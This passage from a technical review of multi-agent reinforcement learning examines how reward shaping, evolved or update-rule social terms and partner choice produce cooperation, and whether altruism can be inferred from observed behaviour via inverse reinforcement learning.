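If an episode ends after $N$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the agent finishes. The usual remedy, which Forbes and colleagues credit to Grześ, is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode. Lu and colleagues include the same condition in their theorem.

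In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a nonzero final potential can change what a selfish player does in the last round. Suppose both players cooperated in the second-to-last round and the partner will cooperate again. A selfish player should now defect. If the potential of 10 still applies in the final state, cooperating pays $3 - 1 = 2$ and defecting pays $5 - 10 = -5$, so the player cooperates. With a final potential of zero, the payoffs are $3 - 10 = -7$ and $5 - 10 = -5$, so it defects. In a last-round probe, the player with the nonzero final potential would look like an agent with a fairness or prosocial term in its reward.

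The error is easy to overlook in long episodes. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps, the leftover amount discounted to the start is only 0.00004 times the final potential, but in the last few steps it is discounted very little.

A designer may want to make the potential depend on the action, for instance to advise cooperating in a certain state. Each action's learned value is then its true value minus its own potential, so the potential no longer cancels when the agent compares actions. Suppose that, given how the agent will act later, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 28, and that cooperating has a potential of 4 and defecting 0. The agent learns values of 26 and 28, so it defects, contrary to the advice. Forbes and colleagues explain that the guarantee holds only if the agent adds the potential back before choosing an action.

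**Mismatched discounts.** Some designers use the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ while the learning algorithm discounts by $\gamma$. The plain difference can be split into two parts:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \left[\gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right] + (1 - \gamma)\, \Phi(s')$$

The bracketed term is harmless. The remaining term adds $1 - \gamma$ times the potential of the state the agent enters to its reward at every step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a potential of 10 on mutual cooperation adds 1 per round. A potential of 30 adds 3, which was enough in the example to make cooperating with an unconditional cooperator the best policy, even though the code would still look like potential-based shaping.

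Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) report a mismatch of this kind in *SAT-MARL*. They trained up to eight agents to carry items between machines in a simulated factory, with penalties for collisions and other violations. In most of their experiments, the shaping used a discount of 1 and the learning algorithms used 0.95. In the schemes where each finished task raised the potential by 1, this difference in effect gave an agent an extra 0.05 at every step for each task it had already finished.

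Ritz and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem requires equal discounts, but they judge the practical impact of the mismatch negligible. They cite a separate scenario with matching discounts and a final potential of zero, in which training also worked. That scenario had a different number of agents and added emergency stops, and they did not run it with mismatched discounts, so it does not measure the effect of the mismatch. Their design also had no environment reward apart from the changes in potential, so there was no separate goal for the shaping to preserve. With matching discounts and a final potential of zero, every policy would in theory earn the same total.

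### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise a potential as the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if the algorithm uses each state's potential as it was when the agent visited that state:

$$F = \gamma\, \Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t)$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the agent reached $s$ and $s'$. The sum still telescopes because the agent gives back on leaving a state the amount it gained on entering. But Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, since no starting table can account for later changes in the potential.

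To test the proof, Devlin and Kudenko used potentials that never settled, drawing a new one at random between 0 and 50 each time an agent entered a state. A single agent in a maze still found the shortest route of 41 steps, though it took longer to learn. In the coordination game, where playing safe now earned a reward of 5, agents without shaping reached the matching equilibrium in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Agents with random potentials reached it more often, and none of them settled on failing to match. The random potentials contained no information about cooperation, but they made it more frequent by changing what the agents tried while learning. An increase in cooperation after a designer adds a term therefore does not by itself show that the term rewards cooperating.

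Bahrpeyma (2026) warns in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that common training methods can stop the potentials from cancelling in the sum. Many algorithms store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. Suppose the potential of mutual cooperation rises from 10 to 20 during training. If the algorithm combines a stored step into mutual cooperation, rewarded with 9 points, with a step out penalized at the new potential, the agent gains 9 points and then loses 20 a round later. After discounting, a round of mutual cooperation appears to produce a net loss of 9 points.

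### Converting other bonuses

Forbes and colleagues developed a way to give almost any bonus the potential form. Their method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation, pays the bonus as usual and takes it all back in the last step of the episode. Because of discounting, it has to take back more than it paid. If an agent receives a bonus of 1 in each of the first three steps of a four-step episode at $\gamma = 0.9$, the final deduction is

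$$\frac{1}{0.9^3} + \frac{1}{0.9^2} + \frac{1}{0.9} \approx 3.72$$

Discounted to the start, this is worth $0.9^3 \times 3.72 \approx 2.71$, exactly as much as the three bonuses. The delay is deliberate, so that the agent can follow the bonus as a hint for a long time before it learns that the bonus adds nothing in the end.

The deduction becomes very large in long episodes. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps, the length of a Harvest episode, a one-point bonus in the first step would require a deduction of about 23,000 points in the last. A more general version, Generalized Reward Matching, lets the designer take bonuses back sooner, as long as the deductions cover each bonus exactly once and never come before it. In two small grid tasks, both methods kept agents from settling on a poor policy that exploited the bonus, and in some cases they sped up training.

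The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's future actions, a condition that *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) restates. Most exploration bonuses satisfy this condition, but empowerment does not, because it values a state partly by what the agent could do from there.

Converting a social term to potential-based shaping would remove the effect designers usually add it for. If the algorithm refunded every guilt penalty at the end of the episode, giving apples away in the Dictate game would lower an agent's total return, and a fully trained agent would keep them. But Hughes and colleagues thought that their penalty also gave agents an early warning of later damage, and a converted penalty would still come soon after each selfish act. A designer could test this by training one group with the original penalty and another with the converted one. If both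 groups cooperated equally well in Cleanup, the early warning would be the more likely explanation. If only the group with the original penalty cooperated, the more likely explanation would be that the penalty for being ahead is never refunded.

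## Cooperation without a social term in the reward function

When agents cooperate without a fairness, prosocial or influence term written into their reward, they still may not have come to care about one another on their own. An evolutionary search may have produced a social term that no programmer wrote, or the rule that updates the policy may give weight to other agents' success while the reward stays selfish. Cooperation may also earn a selfish agent the most reward when its partners adapt or retaliate, as it does against a partner playing grim trigger.

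### Social terms found by evolution

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, replaced the handwritten fairness penalty in Cleanup and Harvest with a small neural network. The network takes in the recent rewards of all five agents and produces a bonus for one of them:

$$u_i = r_i + \mathbf{v}^{T} \max\left(\mathbf{W}^{T} \mathbf{e}_i + \mathbf{b},\; 0\right)$$

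Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ lists the agents' running totals of recent reward, with agent $i$'s own total first. In the most successful version, each total shrinks by 2.5 per cent per step, so an apple counts for half as much after about 27 steps. An evolutionary search sets the numbers in $\mathbf{W}$, $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{b}$.

Within episodes, reinforcement learning adjusts each agent's policy to increase $u_i$. Evolution works more slowly, copying the settings of fitter members of the population and making small random changes to them. Fitness is a moving average of the environment reward per episode (apples minus fines). It excludes the bonus, so a network can't spread simply by producing large bonuses.

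Wang and colleagues drew groups of five from a population of 50 agents, either at random or by matching agents that had recently been about equally cooperative. In Cleanup, they measured cooperativeness by the time an agent had spent cleaning. In Harvest, they measured it by how far an agent's return fell below the average.

| Reward network | Groups | Fitness of the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
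| None | Random | – | About 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| None | Matched | – | No improvement |
| One per agent | Random | The agent's own return | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent | Matched | The agent's own return | High returns |
| One shared by all five | Random | The group's total return | High returns, similar to handwritten inequity aversion |

In random groups, a network that makes its agent clean helps the other four but leaves that agent with fewer apples, so the search tends to favour networks that produce free riders. In matched groups, a cleaner plays with other cleaners and gets more apples itself. The fitness measure was each agent's own return in both cases, so an auditor who read only that measure would find nothing social in it. The pressure towards cooperation came from the matching rule or, with a shared network, from judging the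 network by the whole group's return.

The two games also produced different networks. In Cleanup, one of the two numbers in $\mathbf{v}$ ended up near zero, and Wang and colleagues think agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both numbers were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because the reward also had to discourage overharvesting. For example, if $x$ is the group's recent harvest and the bonus is $\max(x, 0) - 2\max(x - 10, 0)$, the bonus rises until the harvest reaches 10, then falls back to zero at 20. The code for the network is the same in both games, so an auditor would need the evolved numbers, including earlier values if they changed during training.

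These agents have a social preference in the rewarded sense, just as the agents with a handwritten penalty do. The preference is spontaneous only in that nobody chose the final numbers. The researchers chose to feed the other agents' rewards into the network, as well as the matching and fitness rules that made a social bonus useful.

The agents also received their latest bonus as an input to their policies. Deleting the bonus after learning had stopped would therefore change what they observe, and could change their behaviour even though their policies stayed fixed. The earlier conclusion that deleting a social term at that stage would leave behaviour unchanged may not hold here.

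### A social weight in the update rule

Mohamed and colleagues developed fairness and prosocial terms that don't require agents to know one another's rewards. During training, each agent has access to the others' observations and actions but not their rewards. It learns a model that predicts its own reward from what it observed, did and observed next, then applies that model to the other agents' experiences. If eating an apple has earned it 1 point, it counts 1 point for any other agent that eats one.

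The agent can use these estimates in an ordinary social term added to the reward, where anyone who reads the reward code can find it. Alternatively, it can use them to change how the learning algorithm updates the policy, without changing the reward.

An algorithm such as PPO makes an action more or less likely according to its advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected. The expectation comes from a critic, a network that predicts the agent's future reward. In the prosocial version, Mohamed and colleagues add the other agents' average score to the agent's own:

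$$\Psi_i = A_i + \alpha\, \bar{A}_{-i}$$

Here $A_i$ is the agent's own advantage and $\alpha$ is the weight on the others. The agent calculates the others' scores with its own reward model and critic. The method puts all scores on a common scale before adding them.

In the game Escape Room, an agent loses 1 point for pulling a lever. If at least three of the five agents pull in the same step, a door opens and every agent standing at it earns 10. The best possible total is $2 \times 10 - 3 = 17$, but pulling never benefits the agent that pulls. Suppose pulling has a score of −1 for that agent and an average score of 0.8 for the others. With $\alpha = 3$, adding $\alpha$ times the others' average to the agent's own score gives $-1 + 2.4 = 1.4$, so the update makes pulling more likely. The reward for pulling is still −1, and the critic still learns to predict a loss.

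The table shows the group's total return in each game and what the poorest agent received in Cleanup. The fairness version in the last row also credits agents with reward they can expect in the future.

| Training method | Escape Room | Cleanup | Poorest agent in Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | −0.3 | 248 | 5.4 | 211 |
| Prosocial term using true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0.0 | 657 |
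| Prosocial estimates in the update | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83.1 | 416 |
| Inequity aversion using estimates, in the reward | 17.0 | 1,353 | 251.5 | 271 |

Agents whose updates include prosocial estimates have the same reward function as agents trained only on their own reward, but they did far better in all three games. Someone who read only the reward code would call both groups selfish and might mistake the cooperative group's behaviour for a spontaneous preference.

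It is hard to say what the cooperative group prefers. Its members are selfish in the rewarded sense, but that leaves out the added scores that also trained them. Mohamed and colleagues explain that these scores do not correspond to any fixed objective that the agent maximises. A prosocial reward might still best explain why an agent keeps pulling the lever, so the agent could have a social preference in the explanatory sense. An auditor would have to read the update rule to learn where that preference came from.

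Moving a social term from the reward to the update can also change its effect. The agents never escaped the room when inequity aversion was in the update. The comparison between agents only shifted weight from one score to another, so being ahead did not reduce an agent's return.

In Harvest, some of the improvement needed no information about other agents. A control version only rescaled each agent's own reward. Its groups collected 302 apples, compared with 211 under the ordinary reward, and ate them later on average, at step 108 instead of step 46. The poorest agent received 31.2, more than under any other method tested. An observer could easily have read this behavior as restraint for the sake of the group.

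A variant for repeated play in Escape Room produced behaviour that looked like taking turns. Each agent kept a record of everyone's past returns, and the method reduced the gains of any agent that had been ahead. Every agent then got out in some episodes, whereas before the same agents had always pulled the lever for the others. The agents shared this work over time but did not agree on whose turn it was, since exactly three of the five pulled at the first step in 18 per cent of episodes, which is what independent random choices would produce.

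### When agents value things differently

An agent's reward model can recover another agent's reward only if the same events are worth the same to both. To test what happens when they aren't, Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Cleanup and 1 point to the other three. An agent using its own model then misjudged how much an apple was worth to some of the others.

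Returns were still more even with the method than with the versions that had access to the true rewards. The poorest agent received 101 instead of 1 with the prosocial term, and 224 instead of 117 with inequity aversion. Under every method, the two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, so they received about twice the return.

Agents with the true rewards did not respond to the difference in value either, so the experiment can't show whether judging others by one's own reward leads to worse decisions. In training, the method gives weight to what an agent would have received in its partner's place, so it would count each apple the partner ate as a benefit even if the partner gained nothing from apples. Even consistent help would therefore not show that an agent responds to what its partner wants.

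### A social weight used only in training

An update rule can also look selfish in use when its social part was needed only to create it. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to serve as an update rule. After each match, the network uses the agent's own experience and payoffs to change the agent's policy. It sees the partner's actions but not the partner's policy or payoffs.

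To train the base rule, Lee and colleagues had it play against a copy of itself 40 per cent of the time. In those games, they credited both agents with the average of their two returns, which is equivalent to a prosocial weight of 1. A policy change that lowered one agent's return by 1 point and raised its partner's by 2 therefore counted as an improvement of half a point. Against other opponents, they credited the agent only with its own return.

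The weight that training placed on joint success appears in neither the game's reward nor the finished rule's inputs. In a tournament against other methods, the rule had the best average score in games against itself. An auditor with only the finished rule could not attribute that cooperation to selfish learning alone, because training had partly rewarded joint success.

### Selfish learners that cooperate

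Agents sometimes learn to cooperate without any social term in their reward. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved that ordinary Q-learners can move from constant defection to Pavlov, the strategy of cooperating after a round in which both players made the same choice. The learners remember one round, and both act from the same table of Q-values.

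Their conditions are easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose defecting on a cooperator earns 4, mutual cooperation 3, mutual defection 1 and cooperating with a defector 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. In the case without random exploration, learning goes through three stages:

1. Both agents start by defecting, which is worth 10 in the long run. The table initially overestimates this value. As the estimate falls, it drops below the one for cooperating after mutual defection, provided that estimate started above 10. Both agents then try cooperating.
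2. They now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 19.5, the value of continuing to alternate.
3. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started between 19.5 and 30, it is now the higher of the two. The agents keep cooperating.

The optimistic starting estimates made the agents try cooperation, and the environment reward was enough to sustain it. Sharing a table also helped, because both agents switched to cooperation at the same time and neither was exploited while trying it. Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to agents that sometimes explore at random. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning can lead self-interested agents to cooperate when they value the future over short-term temptation.

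An agent can respond to its partner's current policy and also influence what the partner learns. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents to do this while maximising only their own return. An ordinary learner, which they call naive, updates its policy after each batch of episodes. A learning-aware agent remembers many episodes and counts the rewards from all of them, so it can benefit from actions that change its partner's later behaviour.

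In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, learning-aware agents extorted naive ones. They made it worthwhile for the naive partner to cooperate but kept the larger share of the benefits. When two agents that had learned extortion met, each pressured the other to cooperate, and both became cooperative. In groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents, the learning-aware ones also came to cooperate with each other, while groups without naive agents stayed at mutual defection.

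A small two-player version of Cleanup gave a similar result. Learning-aware agents left more of the cleaning to naive partners but divided it more evenly with each other. Each agent's pursuit of its own return explains both patterns. The more even split alone could suggest that the agents valued fairness, but their treatment of naive partners makes that implausible.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without separate naive and learning-aware groups. Their agents played half their games against other learners and half against fixed strategies chosen at random. These strategies provided the variety in partners, and the rewards contained no randomised social preferences. Because an agent did not know which partner it faced, it learned to adapt during the game, which also left it open to extortion. The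 pressure that agents put on each other then led to cooperation.

Agents defected when the researchers told them at the start whom they were facing, and also when they trained only with another learner. The reward was selfish in every condition, so the differences in behavior came from the training partners and the available information. The cooperative agents had learned a disposition to cooperate under mutual pressure, but these results give no evidence that they valued their partner's reward.

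### Teaching a selfish partner to reciprocate

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, combine a social weight with retaliation. Their agent learns Q-values from its own reward and predicts how its partner will respond to each action. It then evaluates the same situation with the roles reversed, again using its own Q-values, and adds the result:

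$$Q_i^C = Q_i(s, a_i, a_j) + \alpha\, Q_i(s, \hat{a}_j, a_i)$$

Here $\hat{a}_j$ is the partner's predicted action. Like Mohamed and colleagues' update method, this leaves the reward unchanged but trains the policy to give weight to the partner's position.

In a single round with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, $\alpha$ acts like a prosocial weight in the reward. When $\alpha$ is above 1/3, the agent cooperates even with a partner that exploits it. In the experiments, an agent trained only in this way earned 0.7 per round against a selfish PPO agent, which earned 3.7.

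Morri and colleagues therefore trained a second, hostile policy that subtracts the partner's estimated value instead of adding it. The agent tracks how much worse its partner has acted than it would expect a cooperator to act. Once this shortfall passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then returns to cooperating.

Two PPO agents playing each other earned a combined 2 points per round. With the switching agent as its partner, a PPO agent learned to cooperate, and the pair earned 5.99 of a possible 6. The PPO agent had an ordinary selfish reward and update rule. Its cooperation is evidence that it learned that defecting would lower its reward with this partner, and doesn't support attributing a social preference to it. In the small version of Cleanup, the differences between partners were within the variation between runs.

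*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) adds a bonus for reciprocity to the reward. Each agent, called a Reciprocator, keeps a balance of how much a partner has helped or harmed it, minus how much it has helped or harmed the partner in return. The bonus for an action is this balance multiplied by the action's effect on the partner's expected return. If the balance is 2, an action that helps the partner by 0.5 earns a bonus of 1. If the balance is −2, an action that harms the partner by 0.5 earns the same bonus.

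The Reciprocator's reward includes a social term, but its partner can cooperate without one. In the prisoner's dilemma, naive learners averaged −1.98 against each other and −1.06 against a Reciprocator, the same as two Reciprocators earned together. In Coins, a grid game where taking the partner's coins harms the partner, naive learners paired with a Reciprocator came to collect more coins of their own colour.

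Two Reciprocators also cooperated in Coins. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that one could argue the dilemma becomes a cooperative game when both agents receive an added reward. They reply that the bonus encourages agents to shape each other's behaviour, which can take the form of cooperation, without rewarding cooperation for its own sake. They are right that the bonus doesn't simply reward cooperation, since it rewards retaliation as readily as help. But it changes the payoffs that both agents learn from, so cooperation between two Reciprocators can't show that selfish agents would have solved the original dilemma. The games with a naive partner are better evidence because only one agent had the bonus.

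In one of those games, the Reciprocator's cooperation rose and fell with the bonus. Once the naive partner became predictable, its actions no longer counted as help or harm, and the bonus faded. The Reciprocator then began to exploit the partner. The partner defected more often in response, the bonus grew again, and the Reciprocator resumed cooperating.

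## What can be inferred from behaviour alone

Anyone with the training code can look for a social term in the reward, in the update rule or in a network that evolution tuned. An observer who has only recordings of the agents' play has to infer any such term from their behaviour. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for rewards that would make the observed policy a good choice.

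Many rewards are usually consistent with the same behaviour. A reward of zero for every outcome, for example, is consistent with anything an agent does, because no policy beats any other. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about games, where a payoff matrix of zeros is compatible with any equilibrium. A quantity is identifiable only if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. The whole reward is never identifiable from behaviour, however long the recording, so researchers have tried to establish which parts of it are.

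### Reward changes that leave behaviour the same

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show what can be inferred about a single agent's reward from its behaviour when the observer knows the environment. If the agent always takes a best action, its behaviour reveals which actions are best but not by how much. For example, in the one-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who always cooperates with a cooperator could have any guilt weight above 0.4.

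An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more than one that never does, provided it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Skalse and colleagues analyse two standard models of such an agent, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. If the observer knows how noisy the agent is, they can work out from the frequency of each action how much better one is than another. Even then, two kinds of change to the reward leave the policy unchanged.

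Two kinds of change to a reward function leave the agent's policy the same. Potential-based shaping shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount. The other kind moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose that cleaning a stretch of river makes an apple grow for another agent half the time. A reward of 2 for the apple and a reward of 1 for cleaning are both worth 1 on average, so they produce the same policy, and recordings from this river can't show whether the agent was after the apple or just the cleaning.

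The difference would matter on a new map where cleaning never made apples grow. An agent rewarded for the apple would gain nothing by cleaning there, while one rewarded for cleaning would still gain 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action has different consequences in two environments, a reward that perfectly fits the behaviour in the first could assign any value to that action in the second. An observer could therefore recover a reward that explains everything a cleaner did and still not know whether the cleaner has a disposition to help.

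### One equilibrium, many games

In a game, the value of an action also depends on what the others do. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handle this by splitting the problem into a separate single-agent problem for each player. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the full set of rewards that would make the observed policies a Nash equilibrium. If nobody randomises, agent $i$'s reward while the others keep to their observed policies must have the form

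$$R_i(s,\vec{a}) = V_i(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\vec{a})\, V_i(s') - A_i(s,\vec{a})$$

Here $V_i$ can be any function of the state. The penalty $A_i$ is zero if agent $i$ also follows its observed policy and can be any size if it doesn't. The two terms with $V_i$ are potential-based shaping with $\Phi = -V_i$, and Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025) also interpret them as reward shaping in *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The recordings place no limit on what agent $i$ would earn if the other agents acted differently, because the data contain no examples of that.

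Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate this with a Stag Hunt in which both players always hunt stag. The only condition on each player's reward is that hunting stag with the partner pays at least as much as switching to hare. These two rewards both meet it:

| Player's reward | Both hunt stag | Stag, partner hunts hare | Hare, partner hunts stag | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
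| Second candidate | 2 | −1 | 2 | −10 |

Neither candidate describes a Stag Hunt. Under the first, hunting stag is at least as good as hunting hare whatever the partner does. Under the second, one player hunting stag while the other hunts hare is also an equilibrium. Both candidates fit the recordings perfectly, but an observer who picked either one could badly mispredict what happens when the partner changes.

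Barbara and colleagues identify a further problem with finite recordings. In an exact equilibrium, a player mixes between two actions only if they have the same expected payoff. Cooperation and defection must therefore have exactly the same expected payoff for a player that defects once in a million rounds, whereas cooperation may have a higher one by any amount for a player that never defects. An observer cannot distinguish these players from a recording of ordinary length, although very different sets of payoffs fit them. The observer can estimate the payoffs if they assume only that play is close to an equilibrium.

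Freihaut and Ramponi's remedy is to assume noisy choices in games as well. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player takes better actions more often, given the equally noisy policies of the others. This equilibrium is unique only if there is enough noise, though they claim uniqueness without that condition. If mistakes are rare, the coordination game between two inequity-averse players in the worked example has one noisy equilibrium near mutual cooperation and another near mutual defection. Inference is still possible because the players' action frequencies carry information about their rewards in whichever equilibrium they reached.

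A designer-added potential-based term leaves the equilibria unchanged, so agents trained with and without it can behave identically, in which case it can't be detected from recordings of their behaviour. A social term does change behaviour, and the reward recovered from that behaviour includes its effect, but the social part can't be distinguished from the rest.

Against a cooperator, a player with a prosocial weight of 0.8 in the prisoner's dilemma values cooperating 0.4 points more than defecting. Against a defector, the difference is 2.2 points. A selfish player would behave the same way in a game with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 2.6 for defecting on a cooperator, 3.2 for cooperating with a defector and 1 for mutual defection. An observer who knows the environment reward can rule out this other game. An observer who doesn't know how much the agents value an apple, or whether they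 enjoy cleaning, needs some other way to separate an agent's own interests from its concern for others.

### Watching the same agent with different partners

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, attempt this separation. They assume that each agent has an own part $o_i$, which depends on the state and its own action, and a weight $w_i$ on the own parts of the others. In a group of $n$ agents, its total reward is

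$$R_i = o_i(s, a_i) + \frac{w_i}{n-1} \sum_{k \neq i} o_k(s, a_k)$$

$w_i$ is a prosocial weight on the other agents' average reward, and if it is negative, the agent gains when the others lose. Villin and Dimitrakakis call the agent's own part of the reward "intrinsic", a word that other papers use for designer-added terms.

They also assume that the agents play a quantal response equilibrium. Let $b$ measure how sharply an agent favours better actions. Its policy $\pi_i$ then satisfies

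$$\frac{\ln \pi_i(a_i \mid s)}{b} = o_i(s, a_i) + \frac{w_i}{n-1} \sum_{k \neq i} \bar{o}_k(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V_i(s')\right] - V_i(s)$$

where $\bar{o}_k(s)$ is what partner $k$ can expect in the current state and $V_i$ is agent $i$'s long-run value. An observer can estimate the left side from recordings if $b$ is known. The partners' rewards in the current state are the same whichever action agent $i$ picks, so they can't affect its choice directly. The weight matters only through $V_i(s')$, when an action leads to states in which the partners do better or worse. A cleaner in Cleanup, for instance, makes a state more likely in which the others can eat.

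An observer with recordings of only one group can always explain the behaviour without altruism. The equation holds exactly if every weight and every $V_i$ is zero and each agent's own part equals the left side. A preference for cleaning itself would then explain why an agent often cleans. Limits on the size of the own parts might exclude this explanation.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that even if the weights were known, each agent's own part of the reward could still contain any potential-based term $\gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\phi(s')] - \phi(s)$, because changes in $V_i$ would cancel its effect on the policy. But the expected next state also depends on the partners' behaviour, so a term that cancels out with one set of partners may not cancel out with another. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore propose observing the same agent in different groups.

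Observing an agent with a second partner can reveal the weight $w$ it places on its partner's reward. In a simplified example, suppose cleaning is worth $c$ to the agent itself and later brings its partner 2 points. If recordings show that the agent values cleaning at 0.6 in total, then $c + 2w = 0.6$. The agent might be selfish and like cleaning, with $c = 0.6$ and $w = 0$, or it might dislike cleaning and care about its partner, with $c = -0.6$ and $w = 0.6$. If a second partner gains only 0.5 points from the cleaning, the selfish agent would still value it at 0.6, while the caring one would value it at $-0.6 + 0.3 = -0.3$ and clean less often.

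### The rank condition

In the full problem, the observer doesn't know the long-run values or the partners' gains in advance. Villin and Dimitrakakis give a condition for two groups, $g$ and $g'$, to differ enough. Let $T^g_a$ be the table of probabilities for moving from each state to each other state when agent $i$ takes action $a$ and its partners in $g$ follow their policies. With $m$ actions and $|S|$ states, the condition is

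$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma T^{g}_{1} & I - \gamma T^{g'}_{1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma T^{g}_{m} & I - \gamma T^{g'}_{m} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1$$

The matrix has $2|S|$ columns, one for each state's unknown long-run value in each group. Its rank is the number of independent changes to these values that would have a visible effect. One such change always remains hidden, because adding the same constant to an agent's reward everywhere never affects its choices. The condition requires all the others to be visible, which means a rank of $2|S| - 1$. If the partners in both groups behaved identically, the left and right halves of the matrix would be the same and the rank would be only $|S|$. In a game with 512 states, the rank would then be 512 instead of the required 1,023.

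If the condition holds for a selfish agent with a known weight, the observer can recover the agent's own part of the reward up to a constant. For an agent that cares about others, errors in the estimates of its partners' own parts can still hide errors in the estimate of its own. This ambiguity disappears once the observer has also seen every partner in two sufficiently different groups. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) show in the conference version of their paper that one extra agent and three groups can be enough. In a two-player game with agents 1, 2 and 3, the observer can see each agent with both of the others by watching the three possible pairs.

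Their main theorem covers the case where the observer doesn't know the weights either. If $n + 1$ agents each appear in two groups that meet the condition, the recordings determine every weight exactly and every own part up to a constant. Suppose an observer guesses too high a weight for agent $i$. To keep the predicted behaviour the same, the observer would have to change something else:

- Long-run values can absorb only a constant, but the error varies with how well the partners do in each state.
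- Agent $i$'s own part would need one correction in the first group and a different one in the second.
- Scaling down the partners' own parts would make the predictions of their behaviour wrong.

The proof mostly covers these adjustments one at a time. It also assumes that the partners' expected rewards vary between states, because a weight on partners who did equally well in every state could not affect behaviour. The experiments are therefore a useful check.

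### Tests in random games and a kitchen

The main test used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Villin and Dimitrakakis created four agents with weights between −5 and 5, which allowed four groups of three, and gave each method 200 recordings of 1,000 steps. The table shows the error in the estimated weights, scaled so that random guessing would score 1.

| Method | Several groups | One group |
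|---|---|---|
| Estimate policies first, then compare them with noisy best responses | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Estimate policies first, then measure the gain from switching | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Compute an equilibrium for every candidate reward | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL, an earlier method | – | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL, an earlier method | – | 3.313 |

The best method needed several groups, as the theory suggests. The two earlier methods received the same total amount of data and the true noise level, but they had only one group, so it is fairest to compare them with the 0.352 in the first row.

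The third method did well even with one group, perhaps because it also assumed that own parts lie between 0 and 1 and are near a typical value unless the data indicate otherwise. Such assumptions rule out many explanations that the theory allows. The method was slow, taking about 6,200 seconds compared with 384 for the best method, and it became less accurate when given more recordings in a set of four-player games.

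An error of 0.024, as a fraction of the error from random guessing, can still be large. If random guessing means drawing a weight evenly between −5 and 5, its expected squared error is about 16.7, and 2.4 per cent of that is 0.4. The typical estimate would then be off by about 0.6, more than half the distance between a selfish agent and one that values the others' average as much as its own part. The theorem guarantees an exact answer only with unlimited data and exact equilibrium play.

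In the second test, three simulated chefs worked in pairs in a kitchen with 3,420 states. One valued deliveries, one valued cooking and one valued both. Their weights were all between −0.25 and 0, making them selfish or slightly hostile. Villin and Dimitrakakis used the estimated rewards to build a replacement for one chef, then varied how much the replacement was supposed to care about its partner. The partner pursued its true interests.

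| Method | Error in weights | Error in own parts | Error in partner's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Best method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

The last column compares the partner's results with those it would have had alongside a replacement built from the true rewards. With the best method and three pairs, the partner benefited almost exactly as intended at every level of altruism. With MAMQL, raising the intended altruism did not help the partner and sometimes made it worse off. The replacement gave weight to its partner's reward, but its estimate of that reward was wrong, and a larger weight made it pursue the wrong goal more strongly.

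In further tests, Villin and Dimitrakakis found that inference became difficult when the agents were either very random or almost deterministic. This is a concern for agents whose training has removed nearly all randomness from their choices. It was also difficult to recover both the own parts and the weights when the starting assumptions about the own parts were too strict or too loose.

### Social terms that don't fit the model

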